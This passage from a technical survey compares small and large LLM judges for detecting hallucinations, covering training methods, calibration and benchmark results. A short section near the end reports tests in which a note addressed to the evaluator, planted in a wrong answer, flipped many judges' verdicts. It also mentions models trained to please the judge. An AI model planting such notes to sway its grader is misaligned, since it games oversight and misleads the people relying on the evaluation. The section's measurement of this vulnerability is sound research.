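Both labels can be wrong. An answer labeled "hallucinated" might name something absent from the passages and still be supported, for example by using another name for a place. A "faithful" answer can contain the right fact plus an invented detail. Yang and colleagues checked only ten of the generator's answers by hand and found that nine were truly hallucinated, which is compatible with a true rate from about 56% to nearly 100%. They describe the noise among the faithful answers as acceptable but give no figure.

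Without the checks, none of the ten answers was hallucinated, and the generator's average reward was 1. The published formula can't produce that average, because it gives 0 for an answer that is never caught and at most 0.9 for any other. The test probably also removed the rule that gives 0 to uncaught answers, so the results may exaggerate how much the other checks matter.

The table shows F1 for whole responses on RAGTruth. All the versions started from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5.

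| Training | Questions | Summaries | Business descriptions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With rationales: SFT | 68.0 | 65.8 | 68.5 | 67.4 |
| With rationales: SFT, then GRPO on human labels | 69.7 | 68.5 | 72.2 | 70.1 |
| With rationales: self-play, round 1 | 69.6 | 70.7 | 78.3 | 72.9 |
| With rationales: round 2 | 70.1 | 71.4 | 79.9 | 73.8 |
| With rationales: round 3 | 71.1 | 70.5 | 81.4 | 74.3 |
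| No rationales: SFT | 75.3 | 69.9 | 91.5 | 78.9 |
| No rationales: SFT, then one round of self-play | 77.4 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 80.5 |

The gains shrank with each round. Most of the improvement came on business descriptions, although the generator wrote only answers to questions. The judge with rationales learned through self-play from its own successful attempts, without a teacher, and nearly matched GPT-4o's 74.5 after three rounds. But the same model trained to list the hallucinated passages without reasoning scored 4.6 points higher after SFT alone.

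Yang and colleagues also tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge on the corrected LLM-AggreFact labels. It scored 82.5 after SFT, 83.8 after one round and 84.4 after two. When the generator stayed fixed, the judge reached 83.3 in the first round and fell to 73.6 in the second. FaithLens averages 86.8 on the same eleven datasets; the paper's figure of 86.4 also includes Hover.

Yang and colleagues take the fall as evidence that the generator has to evolve. But errors that are too easy shouldn't cause such a fall, because a group of eight correct verdicts has zero advantage and leaves the judge unchanged. Once the judge handles the easy examples, a growing share of those it still gets "wrong" may be mislabelled, so that training rewards it for agreeing with bad labels. An evolving generator would delay this by supplying new errors.

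### Gains after supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first because it teaches the output format. *HalluScope* (2026), on a judge for models that handle images as well as text, describes SFT as a way to reduce wasted attempts during reinforcement learning. The further gain from reinforcement learning varies widely.

Dong and colleagues obtained the least encouraging result. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge with SFT on about 5,000 RAGTruth responses, then with GRPO on another 10,000. The judge marks hallucinated passages, and its reward is the F1 score measuring how well its marks overlap with human annotations. If a response contains no hallucinations, the reward is 1 when the judge marks nothing.

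| Training | F1 for marked passages | F1 for whole responses | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.7 | 84.7 | 83.4 | 86.0 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 60.2 | 84.0 | 87.9 | 80.5 |
| SFT, then GRPO with hints | 63.3 | 84.8 | 88.0 | 81.9 |

The last three columns measure only whether the judge flags the right responses. With GRPO, the judge raised fewer false alarms but missed almost 20% of the hallucinated responses, up from 14%, and the overall score fell slightly.

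The reward probably explains some of this. Suppose four attempts to judge a hallucinated response receive rewards of 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0, with the 0 given for marking nothing. The mean is 0.375, so the two attempts at 0.3 get negative advantages even though they correctly flagged the response. On a clean response, the right verdict never gets a negative advantage. Training is therefore more likely to make the judge confident about marking nothing than about flagging. An earlier judge, RL4HS, was trained with adjusted advantages to correct a similar imbalance.

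*SOPO* proposes the version with hints, in which an 80-billion-parameter teacher reads the judge's failed attempt and asks a guiding question without revealing the answer. The judge then tries again for a smaller reward, so it can learn from claims it would otherwise always get wrong. With this training, the judge located errors much better than after SFT, but its score on whole responses was only 0.1 points higher.

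### Pairs without preference training

Pairs can also improve a judge trained by SFT alone. In October 2026, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues studied judges that score one answer at a time in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*. For each labelled answer, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote another answer to the same question that should get the opposite label. DeepSeek-R1 then compared the two in both orders, and they kept the pair only if DeepSeek-R1 picked the intended answer both times. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge both to score single answers and to choose the better answer in a pair.

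On HaluEval, the judge's macro F1 was 88.7 before training, 94.9 after SFT on single answers and 99.6 after SFT on both single answers and pairs. Training on pairs alone gave 90.8. Adding the pairs raised the number of training examples from 792 to 1,538, which may explain some of the gain. HaluEval's artificial errors are also easy for a fine-tuned judge to learn, and Zangooei and colleagues didn't test their hallucination judge on real errors.

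Each of their pairs could also serve as a preference pair for DPO, and its labels could supply rewards for GRPO, but they note that they tried neither.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared SFT, DPO and GRPO in *OmniHallu*, using a 7-billion-parameter judge for claims about images, video and audio. The judge's macro F1 was 71.4 with SFT, 76.9 with DPO and 78.9 with GRPO. GRPO's two-point lead over DPO is hard to interpret because its reward depended on agreement with a panel of larger models as well as on the correct label, and it penalised overconfidence when the panel disagreed.

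Without the reward for agreeing with the panel, GRPO scored 71.6, more than five points below DPO. The paper doesn't describe the DPO pairs, so it's unclear whether they also drew on the panel. *OmniHallu* is therefore better evidence that the panel's verdicts are a useful training signal than that GRPO is better than DPO, and it leaves open which method works better for checking text against a document.

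## September 2026 onward: judges that return only a probability

Most judges trained with GRPO still write a rationale or a list of suspect passages, and each token takes another pass through the model. A decision model receives a text, a question and the allowed answers, and returns a probability for each answer after a single pass. In the airline example, the text would be the interview and the summary, the question would be whether the interview supports the summary, and the allowed answers would be "supported" and "unsupported".

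Classifiers such as MiniCheck also read the document once and return a number, but their developers fixed the question during training. The decision models released since September 2026 accept a new question and new possible answers with every request.

### Reading a verdict from one token

An ordinary language model can already do most of this. Before it writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. If the prompt labels the allowed answers (A) and (B) and stops just where the answer should begin, the scores for "A" and "B" can serve as the verdict. Let $z_y$ be the score of the label for answer $y$. The probability of that answer is

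$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{z_{y'}}}$$

where the sum covers only the allowed answers. Suppose the model gives a score of 1.2 to "A" for supported and 2.6 to "B" for unsupported. The probability of "supported" is then $e^{1.2}/(e^{1.2} + e^{2.6})$, or about 0.20.

In February 2026, Goel, Dsouza and colleagues at Galileo AI described a family of judges built this way in *Luna-2*. Galileo sells the judges. The factuality prompt contains a question, an answer and the reference documents, with an instruction to reply "true" if the documents fully support the answer and "false" otherwise. Galileo freezes a small language model and trains a separate adapter for each kind of check, such as factuality or toxicity. An adapter is a set of extra weights about 3% of the size of the base model, so one graphics processor can hold hundreds of them.

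Training uses the standard cross-entropy loss for classification, computed from the scores of "true" and "false" alone. In the formula Goel and colleagues give, the scores of all other words cancel out, so the loss can't teach the model to give those words negligible probability, although they write that it does. This does no harm because the judge also ignores those words in use.

The factuality adapter needed about 100,000 examples, although according to the paper 2,000 to 5,000 are enough for stable performance. Some of the examples came from customers' data and had human labels. Others were faithful answers into which a large model had inserted errors. Where human labelling was impractical, several large models voted on the label.

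Galileo reports about the same accuracy as GPT-4.1, at $0.02 per million tokens instead of $2 and in about 150 milliseconds instead of three seconds. In the accuracy comparison, GPT-4.1 wrote out its reasoning and judged each example three times, so the savings probably come partly from skipping the reasoning and partly from using a smaller model.

### Jev and the open models

TypeSafe AI released Jev, a general decision model, in September 2026. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe three types of question it accepts: yes or no, a choice from a list, and a rating on an ordered scale. One request can contain many questions about the same text, and Jev answers each independently. In their tests, requests averaged 11.4 questions and typically took about 0.3 seconds. A developer could therefore send a document once and ask about all the atomic facts in a claim together,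 which would avoid much of the extra computation needed when a claim is split into facts.

TypeSafe calls its training method reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions but hasn't published the recipe. The usual reward for a correct verdict wouldn't teach a model calibration, because the reward is the same whether the model reports 0.7 or 0.99. A penalty equal to the squared error of the probability would favor calibrated answers. If 70% of claims of a certain kind are supported, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.29 for reporting 0.99. It is unknown whether Jev's training uses a penalty like this.

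Jev is available only as a hosted service. *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests it alongside the open models that followed but gives no size for it, so it can't be counted as a small judge. Many of the open models have their sizes in their names. Kev comes in versions with 0.8, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and Intern-Decision in versions with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion. Nimble-9B comes from Bespoke Labs, the company behind Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B. Duan and colleagues also trained two models, SII-Decision-4B and SII-Decision-27B, and published the method in full.

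### Learning to skip the reasoning

Their method, Reasoning-to-Readout Self-Distillation, relies on the fact that many models answer better after reasoning than before it. It trains a model to give at once the answer that it would otherwise reach after reasoning. SII-Decision-4B started from Qwen3.5-4B, and the training had four steps:

1. Qwen3.5-4B reasons about a training question twice, producing two separate chains of reasoning.
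2. After each chain, the program adds the words "The correct answer is (" and reads the probabilities of the answer labels from the next token. It discards whatever answer the model wrote.
3. The average of the two sets of probabilities becomes the target.
4. The same model, now shown only the question, trains to match the target at its first answer token.

The model is therefore both teacher and student. No larger model takes part, and the target never includes the correct label. For questions with a fixed list of answers, and leaving out the weights that balance the question types, the loss is

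$$L = -\sum_y \bar q(y)\,\log p_\theta(y \mid x) + \kappa\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\bar q$ is the target, $p_\theta$ is the student's answer, and $p_0$ is the original model's answer without reasoning. The KL term helps preserve the student's existing abilities. Its weight, $\kappa$, is 0.05 for most questions.

Suppose the model initially gives the airline summary a 0.60 probability of being supported. After reasoning, it gives 0.05 in one chain and 0.25 in the other, so the target is 0.15. The first term of the loss starts at 0.86 and would fall to 0.42 if the student matched the target exactly. A target of 0.15 also gives the student more information than the label "unsupported" would, because it reflects some of the doubt left after the reasoning.

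Training makes one pass through the data. It leaves the output layer unchanged, so the finished model takes no more compute to run than the original does without reasoning. SII-Decision-4B takes about 60 milliseconds on short inputs, running on a data-centre processor.

The method needs no labels, so it can use any well-posed question with a list of answers, though good questions were hard to find. Qwen3.8-27B, the base of the larger model, wrote some, but it could already answer them without reasoning, so the student could learn little from them. When questions were generated from templates, the student learned the template, and the gains didn't carry over to real questions. FactCC had a similar problem with its rule-generated errors.

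On the factuality questions in Duan and colleagues' benchmark, SII-Decision-4B scored 79.7%, compared with 77.4% for Qwen3.5-4B with reasoning and 62.8% without it. The comparison with reasoning slightly favors SII-Decision-4B, because they limited Qwen's reasoning to 4,096 tokens and counted invalid outputs as wrong. The comparison without reasoning also overstates the effect of training, because Qwen had to write its probabilities as text. They tested the 27-billion-parameter model more fairly, reading the first token both before and after training, and found that training added about seven points on newly written questions.

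### What goes missing with the rationale

Supervised fine-tuning on rationales trains a judge to reproduce the teacher's reasoning, so it has to write out the steps for each claim. Self-distillation trains the judge only on the conclusions of the reasoning, so it learns to answer immediately. HalluGuard did much worse without its reasoning, but unlike a self-distilled judge, it had not been trained to answer that way.

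In a single pass, the 27-billion-parameter model recovered most of the benefit of reasoning on tasks that involve weighing a text against several labels, such as recognising an emotion, but a quarter or less on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two sets of difficult exam questions. Duan and colleagues explain that such questions need intermediate results, which training on the final answer doesn't reproduce. A decision model should therefore be better at judging claims that can be checked against one passage than claims that require adding up figures from a table.

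The user also gets no explanation. An explanation would let a reader quickly overrule the verdict about the steel division in Rotherham, but with only a probability, that reader would have to search the document. Developers can't check whether a correct verdict was reached for a sound reason, and they can't use a reward for useful explanations like the one in FaithLens.

### Expected calibration error

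What the user gets instead is the probability, which is useful only if the judge is well calibrated, so that a confidence of 0.8 means it is right about 80% of the time. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the verdicts into groups by confidence, usually ten, and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that are right:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|$$

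where group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ verdicts. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts that fall into two groups:

| Verdicts | Average confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 40 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The ECE is $0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.10$, or 0.07, and lower is better. The judge is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second. Merging the groups would nearly cancel these errors, since the overall confidence is 0.83 and the overall accuracy is 0.84. Merging different kinds of material can hide miscalibration in the same way.

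A low ECE doesn't make a judge accurate. On a test where half the claims are supported, a judge that always answered 0.5 would have an ECE of zero but couldn't distinguish supported claims from unsupported ones.

Developers can also adjust calibration without changing accuracy by dividing the scores by a fixed number, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. If the scores of two answers differ by 3, the higher-scoring one gets a probability of 0.95 at a temperature of 1 and 0.82 at a temperature of 2, but the ranking stays the same. The released versions of Kev and Intern-Decision use temperatures from 1.4 to 2.7, while Nimble-9B and both SII-Decision models use 1.

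### Accuracy and calibration by size

Duan and colleagues compared decision models on JEVal, a benchmark they assembled from 36 existing datasets. It has 11,257 questions in English and Chinese on subjects including medicine, law, tool use and personal preferences. The factuality section has only 1,000 of these questions, 800 from HaluEval and 200 from TruthfulQA.

| Judge | Accuracy, all subjects | ECE, all subjects | Accuracy, factuality | ECE, factuality |
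|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev, 0.8 billion | 49.6% | 0.043 | 61.1% | 0.046 |
| Kev, 4 billion | 68.9% | 0.084 | 77.4% | 0.032 |
| Kev, 9 billion | 70.9% | 0.058 | 76.9% | 0.042 |
| Kev, 27 billion | 77.2% | 0.036 | 81.7% | 0.026 |
| Intern-Decision, 0.8 billion | 47.7% | 0.064 | 61.7% | 0.051 |
| Intern-Decision, 2 billion | 55.7% | 0.021 | 68.6% | 0.070 |
| Intern-Decision, 4 billion | 70.7% | 0.015 | 78.2% | 0.054 |
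| SII-Decision, 4 billion | 71.9% | 0.084 | 79.7% | 0.066 |
| Nimble, 9 billion | 73.9% | 0.105 | 79.1% | 0.096 |
| SII-Decision, 27 billion | 79.2% | 0.015 | 83.7% | 0.025 |
| Jev, size unpublished | 78.4% | 0.053 | 84.9% | 0.034 |

Accuracy generally rises with model size, and the largest gain comes below 4 billion parameters. Kev improves by 16 points on the factuality questions from 0.8 to 4 billion parameters, but by only 4 more from 4 to 27 billion. SII-Decision-4B is the most accurate of the small models on these questions, although its lead over Nimble-9B is too small to mean much.

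Calibration follows size less closely. The smallest Kev gets half the questions wrong but has a lower overall ECE than the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions. Overall ECE is also a poor guide to calibration on factuality questions. Intern-Decision-4B has one of the two lowest ECEs across all subjects but an average one on the factuality questions, while the reverse is true of Kev-4B. Tasks that few factuality judges face raise Kev-4B's overall ECE. For example, when finding one value in a long dictionary, it was right 92.5% of the time, but its confidence was far too low.

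JEVal's factuality section mixes questions that need stored knowledge with questions that come with evidence. The next table separates some of them and adds two fact-checking datasets, FEVER and SciFact, which are under other headings there. Each column covers 200 questions, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

| Judge | FEVER | SciFact | HaluEval summaries | TruthfulQA |
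|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev, 0.8 billion | 93.0% | 81.0% | 50.5% | 34.5% |
| Intern-Decision, 2 billion | 92.0% | 87.0% | 62.0% | 57.0% |
| Kev, 4 billion | 95.0% | 92.5% | 77.5% | 59.5% |
| SII-Decision, 4 billion | 95.5% | 87.0% | 74.0% | 63.5% |
| Nimble, 9 billion | 95.5% | 92.0% | 71.5% | 59.5% |
| Kev, 27 billion | 96.0% | 93.0% | 74.0% | 68.5% |
| Jev, size unpublished | 96.5% | 90.0% | 78.5% | 88.5% |

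On tasks that supply evidence, a 4-billion-parameter model does about as well as Kev-27B or Jev. Even the 0.8-billion-parameter Kev scores 93% on FEVER, but it does no better than guessing at choosing between a faithful and a hallucinated summary. Jev's lead in the factuality section comes entirely from TruthfulQA, which has no source documents. On the four parts of HaluEval, Jev averages 84.0% and SII-Decision-4B averages 83.8%.

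These scores are probably higher than a user would see in practice. For FEVER and SciFact, Duan and colleagues kept only claims that the evidence supports or contradicts and left out those it doesn't address. In three of the four HaluEval parts, the judge sees both a faithful and a hallucinated response, but in real use it sees only one.

### Jev on LLM-AggreFact and RAGTruth

Guo and colleagues tested Jev on 44 benchmarks of undesirable behaviour in language models, a few of them about hallucination. The table gives AUC for two kinds of question. The general question is a template filled in with a short description of the failure, and the specific question is tailored to the benchmark. The researchers chose the specific question using half of the examples and scored it on the other half.

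| Benchmark | Examples | General question | Specific question |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact, first set | 150 | 75.5% | 79.2% |
| LLM-AggreFact, second set | 150 | 88.6% | 87.9% |
| SummEdits | 300 | 85.9% | 85.4% |
| RAGTruth | 300 | 78.8% | 88.0% |

These figures can't be compared with the scores in earlier sections. In the first three rows, Llama-3.2-3B had already judged each claim, and Jev had to decide whether that judgment was wrong. The RAGTruth labels come from GPT-4o instead of the original human annotators, so the last row measures agreement with GPT-4o. Jev ranked these cases fairly well without training examples, but the results don't show how well it would do on LLM-AggreFact.

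The calibration results are more useful because they are broken down by benchmark. Jev's expected calibration error was 0.047 with all benchmarks pooled, but the median for a single benchmark was 0.168. A perfectly calibrated judge would score about 0.074 on samples this small. Jev's average predicted probability of failure on a benchmark was typically 12.5 percentage points away from the true failure rate. It was too high on some benchmarks and too low on others, so much of the error cancelled out in the pooled figure.

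So the older classifiers' threshold problem remains. Choosing a new threshold from ten labelled examples per benchmark raised the median F1 from 0.706 to 0.793. The gain came from benchmarks whose labels nobody had validated. On benchmarks with reliable labels, as in the first three rows of the table, ten examples were too few to help, and a threshold of 0.5 did slightly better.

### Doubt and rewording

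Jev is least reliable when the right answer is a middling probability. Duan and colleagues told it how many tickets in a bag had each of four labels, then asked which label a randomly drawn ticket had. Jev picked the most common label in all 100 cases and gave it an average probability of 89%, when the true figure was 36%. They didn't run this test on the open models. Claims that a document partly supports may well cause the same problem, and experts had found many ambiguous claims in LLM-AggreFact.

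The probabilities can also depend on how a question is worded. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Jev on 160 texts, most of them entailment pairs labelled as entailment, neutral or contradiction. For each label, Jev was asked whether it applied and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1. Jev's sums were off by 0.064 on average. Qwen3.8-27B, with no special training and its verdict read from the first token, was off by 0.293, and it answered "no" to both questions in 196 of 480 question pairs. Reading the first token of an ordinary model is therefore risky. Nobody has yet reported whether self-distillation fixes this inconsistency.

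When Li and colleagues asked about the three labels one at a time, Jev's probabilities added up to 1.14 on average rather than 1, so its probability of "yes" tends to be slightly too high. A judge with this bias would be slightly too likely to pass a claim if asked whether the document supports it, and to flag the same claim if asked whether the document contradicts it. Offering all the labels in one question forces the probabilities to add up to 1, but it changed Jev's probability for a given label by about 0.09, so a threshold chosen for one form of the question may not suit the other.

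## Autumn 2026: small judges against large proprietary ones

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues compared five decision models with gpt-6-sol, a large proprietary model from OpenAI, on 9,852 test items covering several kinds of hallucination. The decision models are much cheaper, but none is known to be small. Perplexity Decider (pplx in the paper) and Cloudflare's Clef have 27 billion parameters each. The developers of the other three, Jev, Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, don't report a size. The evidence about small judges therefore comes mostly from other tests.

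The table gives balanced accuracy for each kind of error and the cost of judging 1,000 items.

| Judge | Parameters | Conflict with a source | Contradicts known facts | Invented facts | Contradicts itself | Breaks an instruction | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider | 27 billion | 82.7% | 78.9% | 79.9% | 73.3% | 71.1% | $0.02 |
| Jev | Unpublished | 82.5% | 75.0% | 80.7% | 69.0% | 61.8% | $0.05 |
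| d1 | Unpublished | 75.8% | 67.8% | 70.5% | 58.5% | 62.5% | $0.04 |
| Clef | 27 billion | 68.2% | 72.1% | 71.2% | 61.3% | 64.5% | $0.26 |
| gpt-6-luna | Unpublished | 64.0% | 77.8% | 82.7% | 67.0% | 54.2% | $0.11 |
| gpt-6-sol | Unpublished | 82.7% | 81.6% | 82.1% | 77.1% | 78.9% | $3.13 |

The Decider and Jev match gpt-6-sol at detecting responses that conflict with a source, the usual task for a factuality judge. The Decider trails gpt-6-sol by 3.9 points at detecting responses that contradict themselves and by 7.8 points at detecting those that break instructions.

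Most of the gap on contradictions comes from subtle cases. The Decider caught 91% of the contradictions that the test's makers created by adding a sentence to a document, and gpt-6-sol caught 93%. For contradictions created by replacing a sentence, the figures were 32% and 53%. On instructions, the two judges are 2 points apart for single requests but 17 points apart when the instruction is in a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model.

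The scores on facts about the world combine two datasets, one with artificial errors and one with real ones. Neither judge had a source document. In the first dataset, GPT-4o had inserted a single error into each faulty response, and the Decider scored 94.8% on invented facts, while gpt-6-sol scored 92.6%. On the second, which contains real responses from ChatGPT and Llama, the Decider scored 63.8% and gpt-6-sol 68.4%, so neither was reliable on real errors.

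### Equal scores, opposite errors

The Decider and gpt-6-sol tied on conflicts with a source, but they made very different mistakes. The test contains 943 RAGTruth responses with hallucinations and 1,732 without. The Decider missed 31.5% of the hallucinated responses and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the clean ones, while gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. About 92% of the Decider's warnings were right, compared with 64% of gpt-6-sol's. Some of gpt-6-sol's false alarms may be real hallucinations that the annotators overlooked.

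Two other comparisons found the same pattern on LLM-AggreFact. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared Jev with GPT-6 Astra, a more expensive OpenAI model, on 495 claims. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) tested two commercial decision models and a frontier model, all unnamed, on 2,992 claims. All four authors work for companies that sell related products. The table also includes a HaluEval comparison from *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which does not fit this pattern.

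| Test | Judge | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, 2,675 responses | Perplexity Decider | 31.5% | 3.2% |
| | gpt-6-sol | 5.9% | 28.8% |
| LLM-AggreFact, 495 claims | Jev | 23.2% | 18.2% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 14.1% | 26.6% |
| LLM-AggreFact, 2,992 claims | More accurate decision model | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| | Frontier model | 20.5% | 20.3% |
| HaluEval, 3,000 answers | Jev | 19.9% | 5.6% |
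| | GPT-6 Astra | 20.4% | 2.9% |

In the first three tests, the decision model passes more unsupported claims than the large judge and flags fewer supported ones. A developer who replaces a large judge with a decision model should therefore expect more hallucinations to get through, even if the two have the same balanced accuracy. Adjusting the decision model's threshold would catch some of these hallucinations but also flag more supported claims.

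The tie on RAGTruth also depends on which models wrote the responses. On responses from Llama 2, the Decider scored 85% and gpt-6-sol 78%. On those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the Decider scored 54%, close to guessing, and gpt-6-sol 80%. If the Decider wrongly flagged few of the GPT responses, it caught only about one in ten of their hallucinations. The GPT models produced few hallucinations, so these scores are noisy, but the 26-point gap is probably not just chance.

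One reason may be that stronger models make fewer mistakes per response. The Decider caught 96% of responses with three or more marked errors but only 57% of those with one, while gpt-6-sol caught 99% and 91%. The Decider nearly tied with gpt-6-sol on Llama 2's text, but it could therefore fall clearly behind on text from current models, which probably make fewer errors per response.

### Verdicts that have to be worked out

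On HaluEval, Jev's accuracy was 87.3% and GPT-6 Astra's was 88.4%. Jev cost $0.044 per 1,000 verdicts and typically took 0.15 seconds, while GPT-6 Astra cost $12.18 and took 1.9 seconds. Li and colleagues then rechecked the disputed labels in a sample of 240 answers. Both judges had disagreed with the benchmark's label on 26 of the answers, and in 24 of those cases the evidence didn't support the label. With the corrected labels, Jev scored 95.8% and GPT-6 Astra 98.3%.

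The gap is much wider when the judge has to solve a problem before it can judge the answer. JudgeBench contains pairs of answers to difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and one answer in each pair is objectively correct. The table compares JudgeBench with HaluEval, where the supplied evidence is usually enough to decide, and includes some of the 21 open decision models that Li and colleagues tested.

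| Judge | Parameters | HaluEval | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Unpublished | 89.9% | 93.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unpublished | 88.4% | 93.1% |
| Eikos | 27 billion | 88.8% | 78.6% |
| Perplexity Decider | 27 billion | 88.0% | 82.6% |
| Jev | Unpublished | 87.3% | 78.6% |
| Cygnet | 12 billion | 82.6% | 65.4% |
| CLM | 8 billion | 78.8% | 52.9% |

Li and colleagues distinguish between verdicts that a judge can read off the text and those it must derive. On code, both Jev and GPT-6 Astra found the right answer at least 99% of the time when a bug was visible in the text, but Jev trailed Astra by 21 points when the judge had to trace what a program would do. Jev also trailed by 14 points on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles. Checking a claim that a company's sales rose by a third may also require derivation if the document gives only the two yearly totals.

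Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, compared 4-billion-parameter models and traced the problem to missing reasoning. Kev, a decision model, scored 66.6% on JudgeBench. Qwen3.5-4B, an ordinary language model, scored 65.6% when it answered at once and 84.0% when it could reason for up to 4,000 tokens. Reasoning typically took 117 seconds per verdict on a laptop, whereas Kev took 0.7 seconds. So even a small model can reach many of these verdicts by reasoning, but it then loses its speed advantage.

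A reference answer avoids most of that work. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 write one short answer to each question, then asked the decision models whether a response agreed with it:

| Judge | Parameters | JudgeBench, alone | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kev | 4 billion | 66.6% | 88.0% |
| pplx-flash | 4.5 billion | 70.0% | 91.4% |
| Perplexity Decider | 27 billion | 81.1% | 93.1% |
| Jev | Unpublished | 82.3% | 91.4% |
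| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | Unpublished | 84.4% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | Unpublished | 93.1% | Not tested |

The two small models gained more than 20 points each. A large model still does the hard part, writing the reference, and its mistakes carry over to the verdicts, but many verdicts can share one reference. Grading 16 responses to the same question cost half a cent in total with a reference from GPT-5.6 and 16 calls to Jev, compared with 8 cents when GPT-5.6 did the grading with reasoning.

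### Judges of known small size

The LLM-AggreFact leaderboard gives the most direct comparison of sizes for checking claims against documents. Hobbs and Hinson recorded these balanced accuracies in November 2026:

| Judge | Parameters | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nimble v4 Max | 27 billion | 79.5% |
| Clef | 27 billion | 79.0% |
| Perplexity Decider 1.2 | 27 billion | 78.7% |
| Jev | Unpublished | 78.7% |
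| d1-ultra | Unpublished | 78.5% |
| Nimble v4 | 9 billion | 77.8% |

The unnamed frontier model scored 79.6% on the sample of 2,992 claims, so the 9-billion-parameter Nimble is within about two points of it. Sampling error is about a point in either direction even on the full benchmark, and the public test labels may have been in a model's training data. Nimble also trails the 27-billion-parameter model in its family, and more than half of that gap comes from LFQA and ClaimVerify, which contain long answers to questions. The two models are within a point of each other on six of the other nine datasets.

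Small judges have barely advanced on this benchmark since Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, an older classifier that scored 77.4%. The leaders have changed mainly because developers now enter models with 27 billion parameters. Wrong and ambiguous labels limit how high a judge can score, which probably also keeps the scores close together.

Combined small judges don't quite match a frontier judge either. Hobbs and Hinson describe RAIM, a system by Onofri and Di Pietro that combines the verdicts of ten open judges with 4 to 9 billion parameters. On eight benchmarks for faithfulness to a source, it scored about 2.9 points below a frontier judge and cost about one sixty-fourth as much.

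The small models do worse on broader judging tasks. Across five benchmarks, Subramanian found that five of 14 decision models were statistically indistinguishable from GPT-5.6 without reasoning. The five include Jev and the Decider, but none is known to be small. Kev and pplx-flash were well behind. On LLMBar, which tests whether a judge prefers a response that follows its instructions, they scored 71.8% and 75.2% respectively, compared with 87.8% for GPT-5.6.

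### Long documents and specialist fields

Hobbs and Hinson's two decision models each scored about 80% on documents under 200 words and between 74% and 75% on documents of at least 800 words. The long documents come from a different mix of datasets, so length may not be the only cause of the drop. Hobbs and Hinson don't give the frontier model's scores by length.

One likely difficulty is that a single wrong time or name is easy to miss in a summary that is otherwise right. On AggreFact-CNN, which pairs full news articles with summaries of several sentences, the better of the two decision models caught only 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries when it read each summary as a whole. GauntletScore, the system that Hobbs and Hinson sell, checks each summary in parts, using both decision models and the frontier model, and caught 33. The frontier model scored 75.0% on a sample of these summaries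 without splitting them, compared with 67.1% for the better decision model on the full set.

Subramanian found a larger gap on long inputs in general judging, where even the strongest decision models scored 10 to 12 points below GPT-5.6. Part of this gap may be technical, because some of the models rejected inputs that were too long and Subramanian counted these as errors. Li and colleagues found that Jev's deficit on HaluEval hardly changed with input length, but their longest input in any test was about 3,600 tokens, or a few pages.

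There is little evidence on specialist fields. On the experts' questions in ExpertQA, every leading system on the leaderboard scores between 59% and 61%. The frontier model scored 60.3% on a sample, so a larger judge didn't help. Li and colleagues did not test specialist professional material. Hobbs and Hinson plan to try clinical-trial reports next.

### Tone and planted instructions

In another of Subramanian's tests, the wrong response ended with a note addressed to the evaluator. The note reversed 32% of the verdicts that Kev had got right without it, 23% of Jev's and 17% of pplx-flash's, but under 5% of the Decider's and none from DReX-Max, another decision model. It reversed at most 2.3% for each of the four large generative setups. For Qwen3.5-4B, a small generative model, it reversed 77%, so returning only a probability doesn't explain why a judge is vulnerable.

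Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran twelve bias tests on eight decision models, including Jev, the Decider and two models with 4 billion parameters. In each test, the judge compared two answers before and after one detail changed. In eleven tests, the change should not have affected the verdict. In the twelfth, it broke the better answer's reasoning, so the judge should have switched to the other answer. Each decision model was biased in three to eight tests. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone, such as angry or sad, had the biggest effect, cutting a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Good calibration did not protect against these biases. The decision models were more biased than the large language models of 2026 but cost about one thirty-seventh as much.

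These results are only indirect evidence about factuality. In the tone test, both answers were correct and the better one was just clearer, so a judge could reasonably prefer the answer without the emotional rewriting. The order of two answers also can't affect a judge that checks one claim against a document. But a user who checks text written by strangers, or by a model trained to please the judge, should test for planted instructions.

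### Passing on the doubtful cases

Huang and colleagues had earlier used a cascade to pass a small judge's doubtful cases to GPT-4. Li and colleagues tested one that starts with Jev:

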